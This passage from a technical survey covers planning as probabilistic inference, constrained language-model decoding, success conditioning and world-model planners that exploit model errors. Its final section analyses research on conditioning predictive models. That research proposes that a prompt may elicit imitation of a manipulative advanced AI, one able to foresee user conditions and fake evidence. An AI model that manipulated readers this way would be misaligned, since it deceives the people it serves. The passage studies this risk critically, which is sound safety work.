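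One of their examples is a swarm of locusts in a nature reserve divided into nine cells, each with ten tons of plants. The swarm moves twice a night and eats half the plants in every cell it visits, and the managers can spray one cell in advance. In RDDL, a variable can get only one value per layer of the model, so each extra move per night needs another layer. In a program, the moves are written as a loop, so their number can be changed by editing one constant.

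Their second example cannot be expressed in RDDL. A robot tidies a children's room and may find up to two more toys every minute, with no limit on the total. RDDL describes a fixed network of variables, but here the number of variables keeps growing. The comparison consists of code listings and includes no planning experiment, so it shows that programs can describe these problems more easily, but not that a planner can solve them faster. Brafman and colleagues leave better planning algorithms for such programs to future research.

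They also suggest using these programs to check an agent's worst-case safety by conditioning on the bad event, but this gives the wrong probability. The worst policy for the courier with the parcel is always to take the lift, which fails with probability 0.5. Conditioning on failure under an even prior gives the lift a probability of only 0.83, so a courier who follows that posterior fails with probability 0.43.

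### Keeping choice and chance apart

That error arises because the program uses a random draw for both the courier's choice and chance. Gürtler and Kaminski (2026) use separate operators for the two in *noDice*, where `flip(0.75)` is a coin with a known bias and `nflip()` is a choice with no probability attached. The system then finds the highest probability of a given result over all the ways of making the choices.

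Gürtler and Kaminski give the example of a plane preparing to land while a vehicle crosses the runway. At each step the vehicle moves on with probability 0.5 if it is driving slowly and 0.75 if it is driving fast, and nobody knows how the driver chooses the speed. A sensor reports the right position 90 percent of the time and a random one otherwise. It has reported "before the runway", "on the runway" and "past the runway". Given these reports, the probability that the vehicle is still on the runway is at most 3.6 percent, whatever the driver does. Replacing the driver's choice with a fair coin gives about 2.2 percent, which would make the landing look safer than it may be. Gürtler and Kaminski point out that there is no limit to how far a coin can understate the highest probability.

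With separate operators for choice and chance, the courier's errand needs no prior over routes. The program maximises over routes and averages over chance, which selects the stairs, with a success probability of 0.9. It conditions only on evidence, such as a sensor reading, and maximises the probability of success instead of conditioning on it.

Still, combining choices with conditions can favor the wrong choice. In an example adapted from the noDice paper, a manager counts only the parcels that a courier logs. Half of the days are easy, and the courier logs every parcel and delivers 75 percent on time. On hard days, the courier can work normally, logging half of the parcels and delivering half on time, or carelessly, logging 5 percent and delivering 5 percent on time. Normal work is clearly better when a hard day is considered alone. But over all logged parcels, normal work gives an on-time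 rate of 66.7 percent and careless work gives 71.7 percent, because most of the careless courier's failures go unlogged. Careless work actually lowers the on-time rate for all parcels, logged or not, from 62.5 to 40 percent.

The best choice in one part of such a program can therefore be wrong for the whole program, so the software cannot solve the parts separately and combine the answers. Trying every combination of choices is also impractical, since the number of combinations can double with each additional choice. noDice instead compiles the program into a compact diagram that leaves out irrelevant steps, turns the diagram into a Markov decision process and solves it. It beats leading verification tools on some benchmarks, but it handles only programs without loops whose variables have finitely many possible values.

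## Should a requirement be a hard condition or a soft factor?

A courier firm wants plans that keep its vans out of a pedestrian zone. A programmer can write this requirement in two ways:

```
condition(!entersZone(plan))                          // hard condition
factor(entersZone(plan) ? -penalty / temperature : 0) // soft factor
```

The hard condition multiplies a run's weight by 1 if the van stays out of the zone and by 0 if it enters. A run in which the van enters the zone therefore has posterior probability zero, however high its reward.

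A soft factor multiplies the weight of a violating run by a small positive number. At temperature 1 this number is exp(−penalty), so a penalty of 3 makes violations about 20 times less probable relative to permitted runs. The factor guarantees only this relative reduction, so a violating run can still be more probable than a permitted one if its extra reward exceeds the penalty.

### How large a penalty has to be

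Suppose a plan through the forbidden zone earns 5 more units of reward than a permitted plan before the penalty, the two plans have equal prior probability, and the temperature is 1. The odds of the forbidden plan against the permitted one are exp(5 − penalty). To keep these odds below one in a thousand, the penalty must exceed 5 + log 1000, or about 11.9. Five units cancel the extra reward, and the other 6.9 lower the odds from even to one in a thousand.

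If there are a thousand equally good forbidden plans for every permitted one, their weights add up, and the penalty has to cover another log 1000. It is now about 18.8. In general, with temperature α, the penalty must be at least

extra reward + α · [ log(forbidden plans per permitted plan) + log(1000) ]

| Forbidden plans per permitted plan | Extra reward | Penalty at temperature 1 | Penalty at temperature 0.1 |
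|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 5 | 11.9 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 18.8 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 33.8 | 21.4 |

Lowering the temperature shrinks the part of the penalty that accounts for the number of forbidden plans and the target odds against them, but not the part that cancels their extra reward. The designer therefore has to know how much extra reward a violation could earn. If the penalty is 11.9 and a forbidden plan earns 20 more, the odds are over 3,000 to 1 in favour of the forbidden plan. A penalty that works for short plans can also fail for longer ones, which are more numerous and may earn more.

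An enormous penalty avoids this calculation, but it behaves like a hard condition in practice and has much the same costs.

### Conditions on things the agent does not control

A hard condition helps only if it names the right event. The courier, for example, chooses between the garage and the street, where a tow truck comes half of the time. Adding the hard condition "no tow" removes the runs in which the truck comes, but the reward of −10 had already given those runs almost no weight, so the street's posterior probability is still 0.58. The model now assigns probability zero to a tow, but a courier who draws a parking place from this posterior still has the van towed on 29 percent of trips.

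The programmer should instead put the condition on something the courier decides. For example, `condition(towProbability(place) < 0.01)` calculates the risk of each parking place and removes the street altogether. This protects the van if the calculated risk is accurate.

### What a hard condition costs

Many sampling algorithms improve a run through small changes and use the slope of its log weight to choose a direction. A hard condition either leaves the log weight unchanged or sets it to minus infinity, so it adds no slope. If a parcel must arrive on time, a run that delivers it a minute late gets the same log weight as one that delivers it a week late. A soft factor that subtracts 0.1 from the log weight for each minute of delay gives the sampler a direction to follow.

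Continuous quantities cause a different problem. Suppose two couriers have independent travel times, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 60 minutes, and the programmer conditions on the times being equal. That event has probability zero, so Bayes' rule would divide by zero. One way to avoid this is to require the times to differ by less than some tolerance, then let the tolerance shrink to zero. This gives a posterior average travel time of 30 minutes. Requiring the ratio of the times to approach 1 also makes them equal in the limit, but it gives an average of 40 minutes, because a fixed percentage allows a larger difference in minutes on longer trips.

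*Probabilistic Programming with Exact Conditions* (Stein and Staton, 2023) avoids such limits by defining exact conditions through equations between programs. The paper works this out for discrete and Gaussian variables, and contrasts exact conditions with the scoring in languages such as Stan, where a program weights each run by how probable that run makes the data. A programmer who uses scoring might assume that the travel times differ by random noise of a few minutes. This removes the ambiguity and restores the slope, but someone has to choose the size of the noise.

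Hard conditions can also contradict each other. If the only way to deliver by noon is through the pedestrian zone, requiring both noon delivery and a route outside the zone rules out every run. Jacobs and colleagues note that one cannot update a prior on evidence incompatible with it. With soft factors of −5 for a late delivery and −8 for entering the zone, the planner would choose the late delivery with probability 0.95. Whether soft factors are better depends on the requirement. They let the planner resolve the conflict without anyone noticing, whereas with hard conditions the firm can at least see from the empty posterior that its rules conflict.

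### Conditioning on a distribution

There is a middle course between demanding one value and attaching a penalty. Ordinary conditioning fixes a variable y at a single value. Tolpin, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Conditioning*, condition instead on y having a whole distribution D. A run with choices x gets the weight

exp( Σ_y D(y) · log p(y | x) )

This multiplies the likelihoods of all possible values, each raised to the power of its probability under D. If D puts all its probability on one value, the formula reduces to ordinary conditioning.

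Suppose a firm sends a fraction x of its parcels by bicycle and the rest by van, and we condition on an even split, D. The weight is the square root of x(1 − x), which is 0.5 for x = 0.5, 0.3 for x = 0.9 and zero for x = 1. The more obvious formula, the plain average of the likelihoods, is 0.5x + 0.5(1 − x), which equals 0.5 for every x and so would have no effect. Tolpin and colleagues prefer the first formula partly because its weight is highest where the model's distribution is closest to D in KL divergence.

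They also distinguish it from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's "soft evidence", where y has one value and the observer is unsure which. Here the observer is certain of y's distribution.

Tolpin and Dobkin use this to express Alice's wish to meet Bob as a probability, like her taste in bars. The strength of her wish is the probability that she would choose Bob's bar if she knew where he was going and liked both bars equally. Say that this is 0.9. As before, she and Bob each favour the popular bar with probability 0.55. Conditioning on the distribution of Bob's choices gives

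odds of the popular bar = (0.55 / 0.45) · (0.9 / 0.1)^(0.55 − 0.45) = 1.52

so she goes there with probability 0.60. A hard condition on meeting Bob gives almost the same number, but the two methods respond differently to a stronger wish. At a strength of 0.99995 her probability rises to 0.77, and it approaches 1 as the strength does, which is what Tolpin and Dobkin say a rational Alice should do. The hard condition already treats the wish as absolute and still gives 0.60. The reason is that their formula averages over Bob's choices before exponentiating, so it does not count on luck. At a strength of exactly 1, however, both bars have weight zero, because Bob might be in either, and no posterior remains.

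Tolpin and Dobkin conclude that preferences need no rewards. They conjecture that preferences are by nature "probabilities of choices under clairvoyance", and that maximising a reward only approximates the resulting behaviour. In their own algebra, though, a strength p has exactly the same effect as a reward of log(p / (1 − p)) for the meeting. A strength of 0.9 corresponds to a reward of about 2.2, and 0.99995 to about 10. Because strengths and rewards can each be converted into the other, the conversion can't show which is more basic. In practice, a probability has the advantage of having no units, so nobody has to choose a temperature to go with it.

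The argument also works better for preferences than for costs. In their second experiment, a boat crosses a lake under shifting winds, and each leg has a cost. The policy they infer has a lower average cost than always heading for the goal, but a higher one than the best known policy. A sailor who only wants to minimize cost has no reason to accept the extra cost.

### Text from a language model

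A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token given the text so far. This makes it a ready-made prior over complete texts, and a requirement such as "valid program code" can be a hard condition on it. Outside events can't interfere because all the randomness comes from sampling tokens, so a generator that samples exactly from the posterior always meets the condition.

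Masking is the usual way to make a language model's output meet a hard syntax requirement. Before the model generates each token, a parser finds the tokens that cannot lead to a valid text. The software sets their probabilities to zero and rescales the rest. Every finished text is valid, but its probability usually differs from the one the original model would give it if only valid texts were considered.

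*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with a grammar that allows 17 five-digit binary strings: 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) works through the case in which the model assigns equal probability to all five-digit strings. In the correct posterior, each valid string has probability 1/17. With masking, the first digit is 0 half the time, and the mask then forces four more zeros, so 00000 has probability 1/2.

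The effect can make the model fail to do what the user asked. Park and colleagues prompted the model Mixtral for a binary string ending in 1, and it complied about 90 percent of the time. With masking under this grammar, only 30 percent of its strings ended in 1.

The exact rule for the next token is

posterior probability = model's probability · c(text with the token) / c(text so far)

where c is the probability that the model, continuing freely, would end up with a valid text. This is the backward message of control as inference, with "the text is valid" as the success event. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) identifies the rule as a Doob h-transform, a standard construction for conditioning a random process on how it ends. In the example, c is 1/16 after a 0, 1 after a 1 and 17/32 at the start. The rule gives a first 0 the probability 1/2 · (1/16) / (17/32), or 1/17. Masking replaces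 every positive c with 1.

Calculating c exactly is impractical because c depends on all possible continuations. In a small grid world, many paths lead to the same cell and can share its message. But a language model's predictions depend on the whole text so far, so different texts can rarely share a message.

*Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a language model must continue "The Fed says" without using any word longer than five letters. Masking produced fragments such as "mortg" and "infl", which are within the limit but hard to continue without breaking it. Sampling from an approximate posterior produced whole sentences in short words.

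They also warn against searching for the single most probable text. For the same prompt, that search found the one-word answer "no", which has a probability of about 1 in 125,000. It beats every longer answer only because those split their probability among so many variants. Sampling from the posterior is often better for text, because the prior captures most of what makes the text good, although it was worse than taking the most probable option for the courier choosing a route.

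### Correcting the mask

Sequential Monte Carlo keeps the mask and corrects for it with weights. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, start several texts side by side and repeat three steps:

1. Extend each text by one token, using the mask.
2. Multiply its weight by the total probability that the model gave to the permitted tokens. Apply any further checks that are too slow to run on every possible token.
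3. If the weights have become very uneven, replace low-weight texts with copies of high-weight ones.

In the binary example, a string that starts with 1 is never restricted, so its weight stays at 1. A string that starts with 0 loses half of the model's probability at each of the next four digits, so its weight falls to 1/16. Half of the strings start with each digit, so the weighted share of 00000 is (1/16) / (1 + 1/16), or 1/17 again.

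Loula and colleagues tested the method with ten texts at a time on four tasks. The extra checks included running a partly written program on a test case to look for errors, and simulating a plan to see whether it reached the stated goal. The scores are accuracies, except on the molecule task, where they measure how drug-like the result is. The data science task used no mask because the model already wrote valid Python.

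| Task | Model alone | Mask | Mask and weights | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring a goal | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Designing molecules | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| Data science code | 0.21 | – | – | 0.41 |
| Database queries | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

Correcting the mask's distortion made a modest difference, but none to inferring goals. Loula and colleagues suggest that the distortion may be milder in these tasks than in ordinary prose. Most of the improvement came from the extra checks and copying promising texts. With the full method, a small model often beat one more than eight times its size. With weights alone, the number of texts needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the posterior and the masked distribution. Copying promising texts during generation reduces that number. On three of the four tasks, the full method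 used a tenth as many texts as the same weights and checks without copying, and did at least as well.

Park and colleagues estimate c directly. Their algorithm, ASAp, starts out identical to masking, records how much probability each sample lost to invalid tokens, and lowers its estimates of c accordingly. It converges to the exact posterior, but this can take many samples. On one string-manipulation problem, ASAp produced a correct solution in 1,588 of 2,000 samples and masking in 12. On another, ASAp produced 69 and masking 363, because masking happened to favour the most probable output. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp is slow because it has to encounter each error before ruling it out, so with very many possible errors it is hardly faster than rejection sampling.

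*GrammarRL* (2026) leaves the mask uncorrected and trains the model to do well under it, using a reward for each complete text.

Even an exact sampler guarantees only the condition as written. In Loula and colleagues' test, the grammar for database queries ensures that every column name exists in some table, but not that it exists in the table the query uses, so they needed a separate check for that. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) studies such mismatches by distinguishing the code a model tends to write, the code the user wants and the code the constraint allows. When the constraint matched what the user wanted, it helped a small model, Gemma-2-2B, more than the larger Qwen-2.5-32B. A constraint that is too loose allows wrong programs, and one that is too strict excludes correct ones, which more sampling cannot recover.

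### Requirements on the whole distribution

Some requirements do not apply to any single output. "Half of the biographies should be about women" is an example, since no one biography can satisfy or violate it. A programmer might try to express it with a coin:

```
var biography = function() {
  var text = writeBiography()
  var wantWoman = flip(0.5)
  condition(isAboutWoman(text) == wantWoman)
  return text
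}
```

This has no effect, because every text passes the condition with probability one half, which leaves the posterior over texts equal to the prior. The coin has to be flipped first, outside the inference, and the result then determines which of two inferences to run.

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, give a general solution. They look for the distribution that meets the required averages and is otherwise as close as possible to the original model in KL divergence. If φ(x) is 1 for a biography about a woman and 0 otherwise, the answer has the form

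p(x) ∝ (original probability of x) · exp( λ · φ(x) )

A requirement that half of a model's biographies be about women is a soft factor whose strength λ follows from the target. In one study, the model wrote about women in 7.4 percent of its biographies. To raise this to half, the factor must multiply the odds by 0.926/0.074, or 12.5, so λ is ln 12.5, or about 2.5. As the target approaches 100 percent, λ grows without limit and the factor approaches a hard condition. Requiring half moves the distribution 0.65 nats from the original, compared with 2.60 nats for requiring all.

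The right λ depends on the prior. If the original share were 20 percent, the same factor would raise it to 76 percent, so no fixed reward will produce a share of half for every model. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, argues that fine-tuning on a reward with a KL penalty is a special case of matching a target distribution.

Khalifa and colleagues estimate λ by reweighting samples from the original model, then train a second model to imitate the target distribution. In their experiment, the share of biographies about women rose from 7.4 percent to a little over a third, well short of the intended half. Their search for λ stops once the squared error is below 0.01, so the share in the target distribution itself could be just over 40 percent. The rest of the shortfall presumably arises because the second model imitates that distribution imperfectly.

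## What happens when the success conditioned on is improbable?

Conditioning on a hard requirement with prior probability p gives a posterior whose KL divergence from the prior is log(1/p), so conditioning on a rarer success moves the distribution further. For example, 7.4% of the language model's biographies were already about women, so requiring every biography to be about a woman moved the model's distribution by log(1/0.074) = 2.60 nats.

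### The limit of 1/p

Let S be a success event with prior probability p, and let E be any other event in the model, such as "the courier takes the stairs" or "the map is wrong". Then

P(E | S) = P(E and S) / p

P(E and S) ≤ P(E), so P(E | S) ≤ P(E) / p

Conditioning on S can therefore multiply the probability of another event by at most 1/p. It reaches this limit when E makes success certain.

Conditioning on a likely success changes probabilities little. The courier who chooses between the stairs and the lift by coin toss delivers in time with probability 0.7, so no event can become more than 1.43 times as probable. Conditioning on eight successes sharpened the choice of route, but it also raised the limit to 4.6, because all eight deliveries arrive in time with probability 0.22. If the probability of success is one in a million, the limit is a million, and conditioning can make even very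 improbable events likely. The same limit applies to soft factors, with the average weight in place of p, if no run's weight exceeds 1.

If success has probability p, rejection sampling needs 1/p runs on average to find one success, and about 4.6/p runs to have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one. For a one-in-a-million success, that is 4.6 million runs. Sequential Monte Carlo can take much less computation if the programmer can break the success into stages. With six stages that each have a probability of one in ten, it needs roughly ten tries per stage, provided that the runs that pass the early stages can also pass the later ones.

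The number of plans a planner draws also limits what it can find. If it draws N plans and keeps the best, the chance that the chosen plan is of a particular kind is at most N times the chance that a single draw is of that kind. A planner that draws 100 plans will therefore rarely choose a kind of plan that turns up once in a million draws.

### When the model is wrong

Suppose a plan really succeeds once in a million runs, and there is one chance in ten thousand that the model is wrong in a way that makes success certain. Conditioning on success gives the error a posterior probability of

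0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9999 · 0.000001) = 0.99

With the same chance of an error, the result depends on how often the plan really succeeds:

| Real success rate | Posterior probability of the error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.50 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.99 |

If the program has a variable for "the model is wrong", the programmer can read this posterior as a warning. But most models have no such variable, and the error is part of the model. For example, a courier may plan with a map that shows a bridge that no longer exists. One random route in a million really meets the deadline, while one in ten thousand meets it only on the map, by crossing the missing bridge. About 99 percent of the routes that succeed on the map therefore use the bridge, and the courier cannot tell from the map that they will fail.

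Conditioning still helps here, because about 1 percent of the selected routes really work, almost 10,000 times the rate among random routes. If the courier can check routes before setting out, about a hundred checks should be enough to find a good one. Without a check, the map's prediction of success is almost worthless.

### Planners that find the errors

The same selection happens when planners search a world model, a neural network that predicts what will follow an action. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested planners on three published world models that predict features of camera images. One planner was the cross-entropy method, which drew 300 action sequences, kept the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, sampled again around them, and repeated this 30 times. Each round resembles conditioning on being in the best tenth, although the method minimises a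 cost and does not condition on success. If resampling exactly reproduced the distribution of the best tenth each time, eleven rounds would select for an event with a probability of one in a hundred billion.

In the Wall task, an agent has to go through a door into another room. The team ran the current plan after every round of planning. The success rate peaked at 56 percent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 percent after 30 and 28 percent after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. In seven of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 percent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 percent. The worst result came from a planner based on path integral control.

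The team traced the failures on Wall to a mistake in the training data. The recorded positions changed by only half as much as the images showed, so the model underestimated how far actions moved the agent, and the planner chose actions that were too large. Correcting the labels and retraining raised the final success rate from 39 to 82 percent. The predicted cost was about as low for plans that failed as for plans that worked, so it was useless for identifying bad plans.

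Tian and colleagues also found a repair that leaves the world model unchanged. A second network estimates the actions from the predicted states, and the planner penalises any mismatch with the actions it planned. The penalty raised the success rate on Wall to 76 percent. Replanning also helps, even without the repair. Under the task's standard procedure, which stops each search after ten rounds, the unrepaired planner solved 88 percent of the problems by its second plan.

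Even when no planner is searching for their errors, some world models predict success for actions that fail. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, altered successful robot demonstrations and executed the altered versions to see which failed. A model retrained only on its official data predicted success for 80 percent of 484 failures from one set of simulated tasks. Adding altered demonstrations and their actual outcomes to the training data reduced this to between 30 and 43 percent. On a physical arm, the rate of false successes was 90 percent after training on successes alone and 33 percent after training that included altered demonstrations.

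These error rates are far above one in ten thousand. Suppose they held for a set of plans of which 1 percent work. The unrepaired model also predicted failure for 31 percent of successful actions, so keeping only the plans it predicted would succeed would leave the share of working plans at about 1 percent. With the best repaired model, the share would rise only to 2 percent. The bias can also be towards failure. On another set of tasks, the same model predicted failure for almost every action, including 99 percent of those that succeeded.

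Other robotics studies found a bias towards success. In *MiraBench* (2026), a world model shows a robot lifting a milk carton when the real lift failed. The paper attributes this to training data that consist mostly of successes. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that existing models invent completed tasks after failed grasps. Its own model reduced the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026), which uses a video model to choose the best of several plans, finds higher success rates in the model than in the environment.

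### Asking a generative planner for a high return

A diffusion planner learns from recorded trajectories to turn random noise into a plausible trajectory in many small steps. To get a high return, it aims to sample from its learned prior multiplied by the exponential of the return. *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning* (Lee and Choi, 2025) explains that the correct adjustment at each step depends on the logarithm of an average of exponentiated returns, which has the same form as a soft value. Many planners instead use a network that predicts the plain average return.

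Lee and Choi prove that the resulting error can grow with the square root of the number of quantities in the plan, which makes long plans especially vulnerable. The adjustments can then make a plan physically impossible. In their maze tests, some plans went straight through walls. Those tests specified only a start and a goal, so they do not show how much harm a request for a high return does. Their remedy moves the plan back towards similar recorded trajectories at every step. In mazes with a simulated four-legged robot, it raised the average score of a standard diffusion planner from 13.3 to 34.2, and that of a two-level planner from 55.3 to 86.7.

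Other requests can cause similar failures. *Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser* (2026) warns that strong guidance towards safety can produce plans that meet the safety constraint but that the robot cannot carry out. According to *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (2025), adding intermediate goals that were absent from training often leads to poor or impossible paths.

The evidence on very high target returns is mixed. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) finds that Decision Transformer often misses the requested return where its training data are sparse. But *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) describes a diffusion world model that often did better with targets above the highest return in its data. *Generative Actor Critic* (2025) also reports that extremely high targets did not make its planner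 perform worse.

These results are compatible because a return that never occurs in the data has no posterior to learn from. As Rawat notes, training does not constrain what the network does when asked for such a return. Its output may be sensible or impossible, and the 1/p limit guarantees neither because it applies to exact conditioning.

### Why imitating real successes cannot make a policy worse

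Conditioning on success is much safer when the successes really happened. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) studies the common procedure of training a new policy to imitate the actions in an existing policy's successful trajectories. AI developers use it, for example, when they train a language model on its own correct answers.

Let Q(s, a) be the probability of success if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the old policy. Let V(s) be the probability of success before it chooses an action. By Bayes' rule,

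π_new(a | s) = π_old(a | s) · Q(s, a) / V(s)

Since Q is at most 1, no action becomes more than 1/V times as probable. This is the 1/p limit for a single state.

Russo proves that this new policy solves a trust-region problem. Trust-region methods look for the largest estimated improvement while limiting how far the policy can move, because estimates made under the old policy become less reliable further away from it. In this case, the estimated improvement measures how much the new choices raise the probability of success in the states that the old policy visits, assuming that the old policy takes over after each choice. The distance is the chi-squared divergence:

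χ² = Σ_a π_old(a | s) · ( π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s) − 1 )²

The limit on this distance is the "action-influence", which is the variance of Q(s, a) over the old policy's actions, divided by V(s)². It is large when the choice of action makes a big difference to success. Both the distance and the limit are sums over states, weighted by how often successful trajectories visit them. The old policy and the environment determine the limit, so nobody has to choose it.

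At every state, the relative improvement from choosing one action by the new policy equals both the chi-squared divergence of the new policy from the old one and the action-influence. For the courier, Q is 0.9 for the stairs and 0.5 for the lift, and V is 0.7, so the action-influence is (0.2/0.7)², or 0.082. The new policy takes the stairs with probability 0.643, which gives a chi-squared divergence of 0.082. The success rate rises from 0.70 to 0.757, an improvement of 8.2 percent.

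Russo illustrates the main weakness with two slot-machine arms that succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. The old policy picks each arm half of the time and succeeds with probability 0.5. Conditioning on success gives a new policy that picks the better arm with probability 0.505, which raises the success rate to 0.50005. The best possible rate is 0.505, so conditioning closes only 1 percent of the gap. Raising the probability of picking the better arm to 99 percent would take 230 rounds of conditioning and retraining. Each round conditions on an event with probability of about one half, whereas conditioning the original policy on 230 successes in a row would mean conditioning on an event with probability below 10⁻⁶⁸.

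The new policy cannot be worse than the old one. If the agent uses the new policy for one action and the old one afterwards, its probability of success is

Σ_a π_new(a | s) · Q(s, a) = (average of Q²) / V

The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so this is at least V²/V, or V. For the same reason, also using the new policy for the second action cannot lower the probability of success, and neither can using it for each later action. If all actions are equally good, the policy stays the same.

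This proof holds even when outcomes are random, but it applies only to the probability of the event that defines success. In the parking problem, where the exponential of the reward defined success, conditioning raised the probability of success from 0.43 to 0.44 but lowered the average reward from −3 to −3.30. If a world model generates the trajectories, the proof covers only the success rate that model predicts.

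Russo calls success conditioning conservative because a chi-squared limit makes it hard to shift probability to rare actions. Suppose the old policy takes an action once in a million choices. With a chi-squared limit of 1, a new policy can take it at most 0.1 percent of the time, whereas a KL limit of 1 nat would allow about 9.5 percent. But the limit in success conditioning isn't fixed. It equals the action-influence, which can be as high as 1/V − 1. If the rare action is the only one that ever succeeds, the limit is almost a million and the new policy always takes that action. So the method is conservative when success is common, but may not be when success is rare.

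The equality also lets developers test for improvement without running the new policy, by calculating the chi-squared divergence from the two policies' action probabilities on the successful trajectories. If the divergence is small, the policy has improved little. This applies to exact conditioning, and a network that imitates the successful actions imperfectly can still do worse than the old policy.

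### Raising the bar for success

Many tasks have a return instead of a yes-or-no outcome. We can treat a return between 0 and 1 as a probability of success, as Toussaint and Storkey did with rewards, and label each trajectory by flipping a coin that lands on success with that probability. Russo calls this a faithful reward, since the success rate then equals the average return and the guarantee applies to the average return. More commonly, a trajectory counts as a success if its return exceeds a threshold.

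Using a threshold instead of faithful labels multiplies the one-step improvement by two factors. The first is the square root of the ratio of the threshold's action-influence to that of the faithful labels, which is above 1 if the threshold separates the actions more sharply. The second is the correlation between the actions' advantages (their values minus the average) under the threshold and under the true return. If this correlation is negative, the new policy chooses worse actions on average than the old one.

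In Russo's example, a policy chooses among 100 arms with equal probability. One arm has an average return of 0.9, and its returns are nearly always close to that. The other 99 average 0.5, but their returns are often close to 0 or 1. The table shows the effect of one round of conditioning in a simplified version, where the good arm's return follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution and each other arm's follows Beta(0.5, 0.5).

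| Definition of success | Probability of success | New probability of the good arm | New average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conditioning | – | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| Faithful labels | 0.50 | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Return above 0.8 | 0.30 | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Return above 0.9 | 0.21 | 2.8% | 0.511 |
| Return above 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.2% | 0.501 |

A threshold of 0.8 works better than the faithful labels because the good arm passes it 92 percent of the time and the others 30 percent. At 0.99, the good arm passes 1.5 percent of the time and the others 6.4 percent, so conditioning on success favours the arms that depend on luck, even though success isn't extremely rare.

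### Unwanted explanations for good outcomes

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) applies similar reasoning to language models. It treats a language model as a predictor of text, so a prompt conditions the model on certain text having appeared somewhere. A user who wants a brilliant research paper could write its title page and let the model predict the rest, but the most probable continuation may not be brilliant research.

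Some unwanted explanations are harmless, such as the text being fiction, a joke or a prompt that somebody made up. The main worry is that another AI system wrote the paper. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess, which in 1990 would have been played by exceptional humans but in 2022 was almost certainly played by a computer. If the requested work is beyond what people are likely to produce, the best explanation may be that an advanced AI wrote it, possibly one trying to manipulate its readers. The model's imitation of such an AI could be dangerous even if the model is less capable.

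*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (james.lucassen and evhub, 2022), an earlier post, puts this in terms of odds. The post assumes that a manipulative AI could foresee the user's condition and make it come true. If the condition would otherwise have probability x, conditioning on it multiplies the odds of such an AI by 1/x. Suppose the model gives a manipulative AI a prior probability of one in a thousand. A condition with a probability of one in a hundred raises this to 9 percent, one in a thousand to 50 percent, and one in a hundred thousand to 99 percent.

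A user could add conditions that make advanced AI less likely, such as a disaster that destroys chip factories. But each added condition makes the scenario less probable, and a manipulative AI that already exists could fake evidence that the conditions hold. The conditions are therefore unsafe if, together, they are less probable than the prior probability of such an AI.

Splitting the work into separate requests can reduce the risk. With the same prior of one in a thousand, imposing two independent one-in-a-hundred conditions together gives a 91 percent risk of a manipulative AI. If the user imposes them in separate runs, the risk that at least one run involves such an AI is about 17 percent. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this fails if the user feeds one run's output into the next, since a year of research that appears overnight is even less probable than the original condition.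 The risk also grows with the number of runs. If each run independently has a probability r of involving a manipulative AI, the user should expect to encounter one after about 1/r runs.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on untested assumptions. One is that language models work as predictors of the world. Hubinger and colleagues list several alternatives and are unsure how well the description fits models trained on human feedback. In their main example, a version of GPT-3.5 ended an essay on AI by attributing it to "an AI writer", and they acknowledge that the model's training may have biased it towards this answer.

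Another assumption is that the condition has no ordinary explanation. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title of a paper presenting a full solution to AI safety, it wrote that there is no single solution. Many papers fall short of their claims, so the most likely result of asking for a brilliant paper may be a mediocre one. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that the model might assume research is further along, which would make the good outcome less surprising, so the explanation would not have to be as strange.

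In a comment on the 2022 post, Adam Jermyn, later a co-author of *Conditioning Predictive Models*, questioned the assumption that the AI could foresee the condition and proposed choosing at random among several conditions, so that the AI would have to guess. Lucassen replied with an example of four mutually exclusive conditions, each with a probability of 1/8. If the user picks one at random, an AI that guesses has a 1/4 chance of matching it, twice the chance of the condition occurring without an AI, so the odds of manipulation double. Conditioning on "one of the four happens" also doubles the odds, because that event has a probability of 1/2 without an AI and 1 with one. Choosing at random is therefore no safer than using the broader condition. Jermyn accepted this and concluded that the user should choose the least specific condition that still serves their purpose.

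## Is reinforcement learning really probabilistic inference?

The planners discussed so far had a model of the world, even if the model was wrong. An agent in reinforcement learning usually starts without one and has to learn by acting which actions lead to reward. Calling this "inference" can mean two things. The strong claim is that learning to act is an inference problem, so an agent that infers correctly will also learn well. The weak claim is that some learning algorithms can be interpreted as inference, and that doing so helps people design and compare them.

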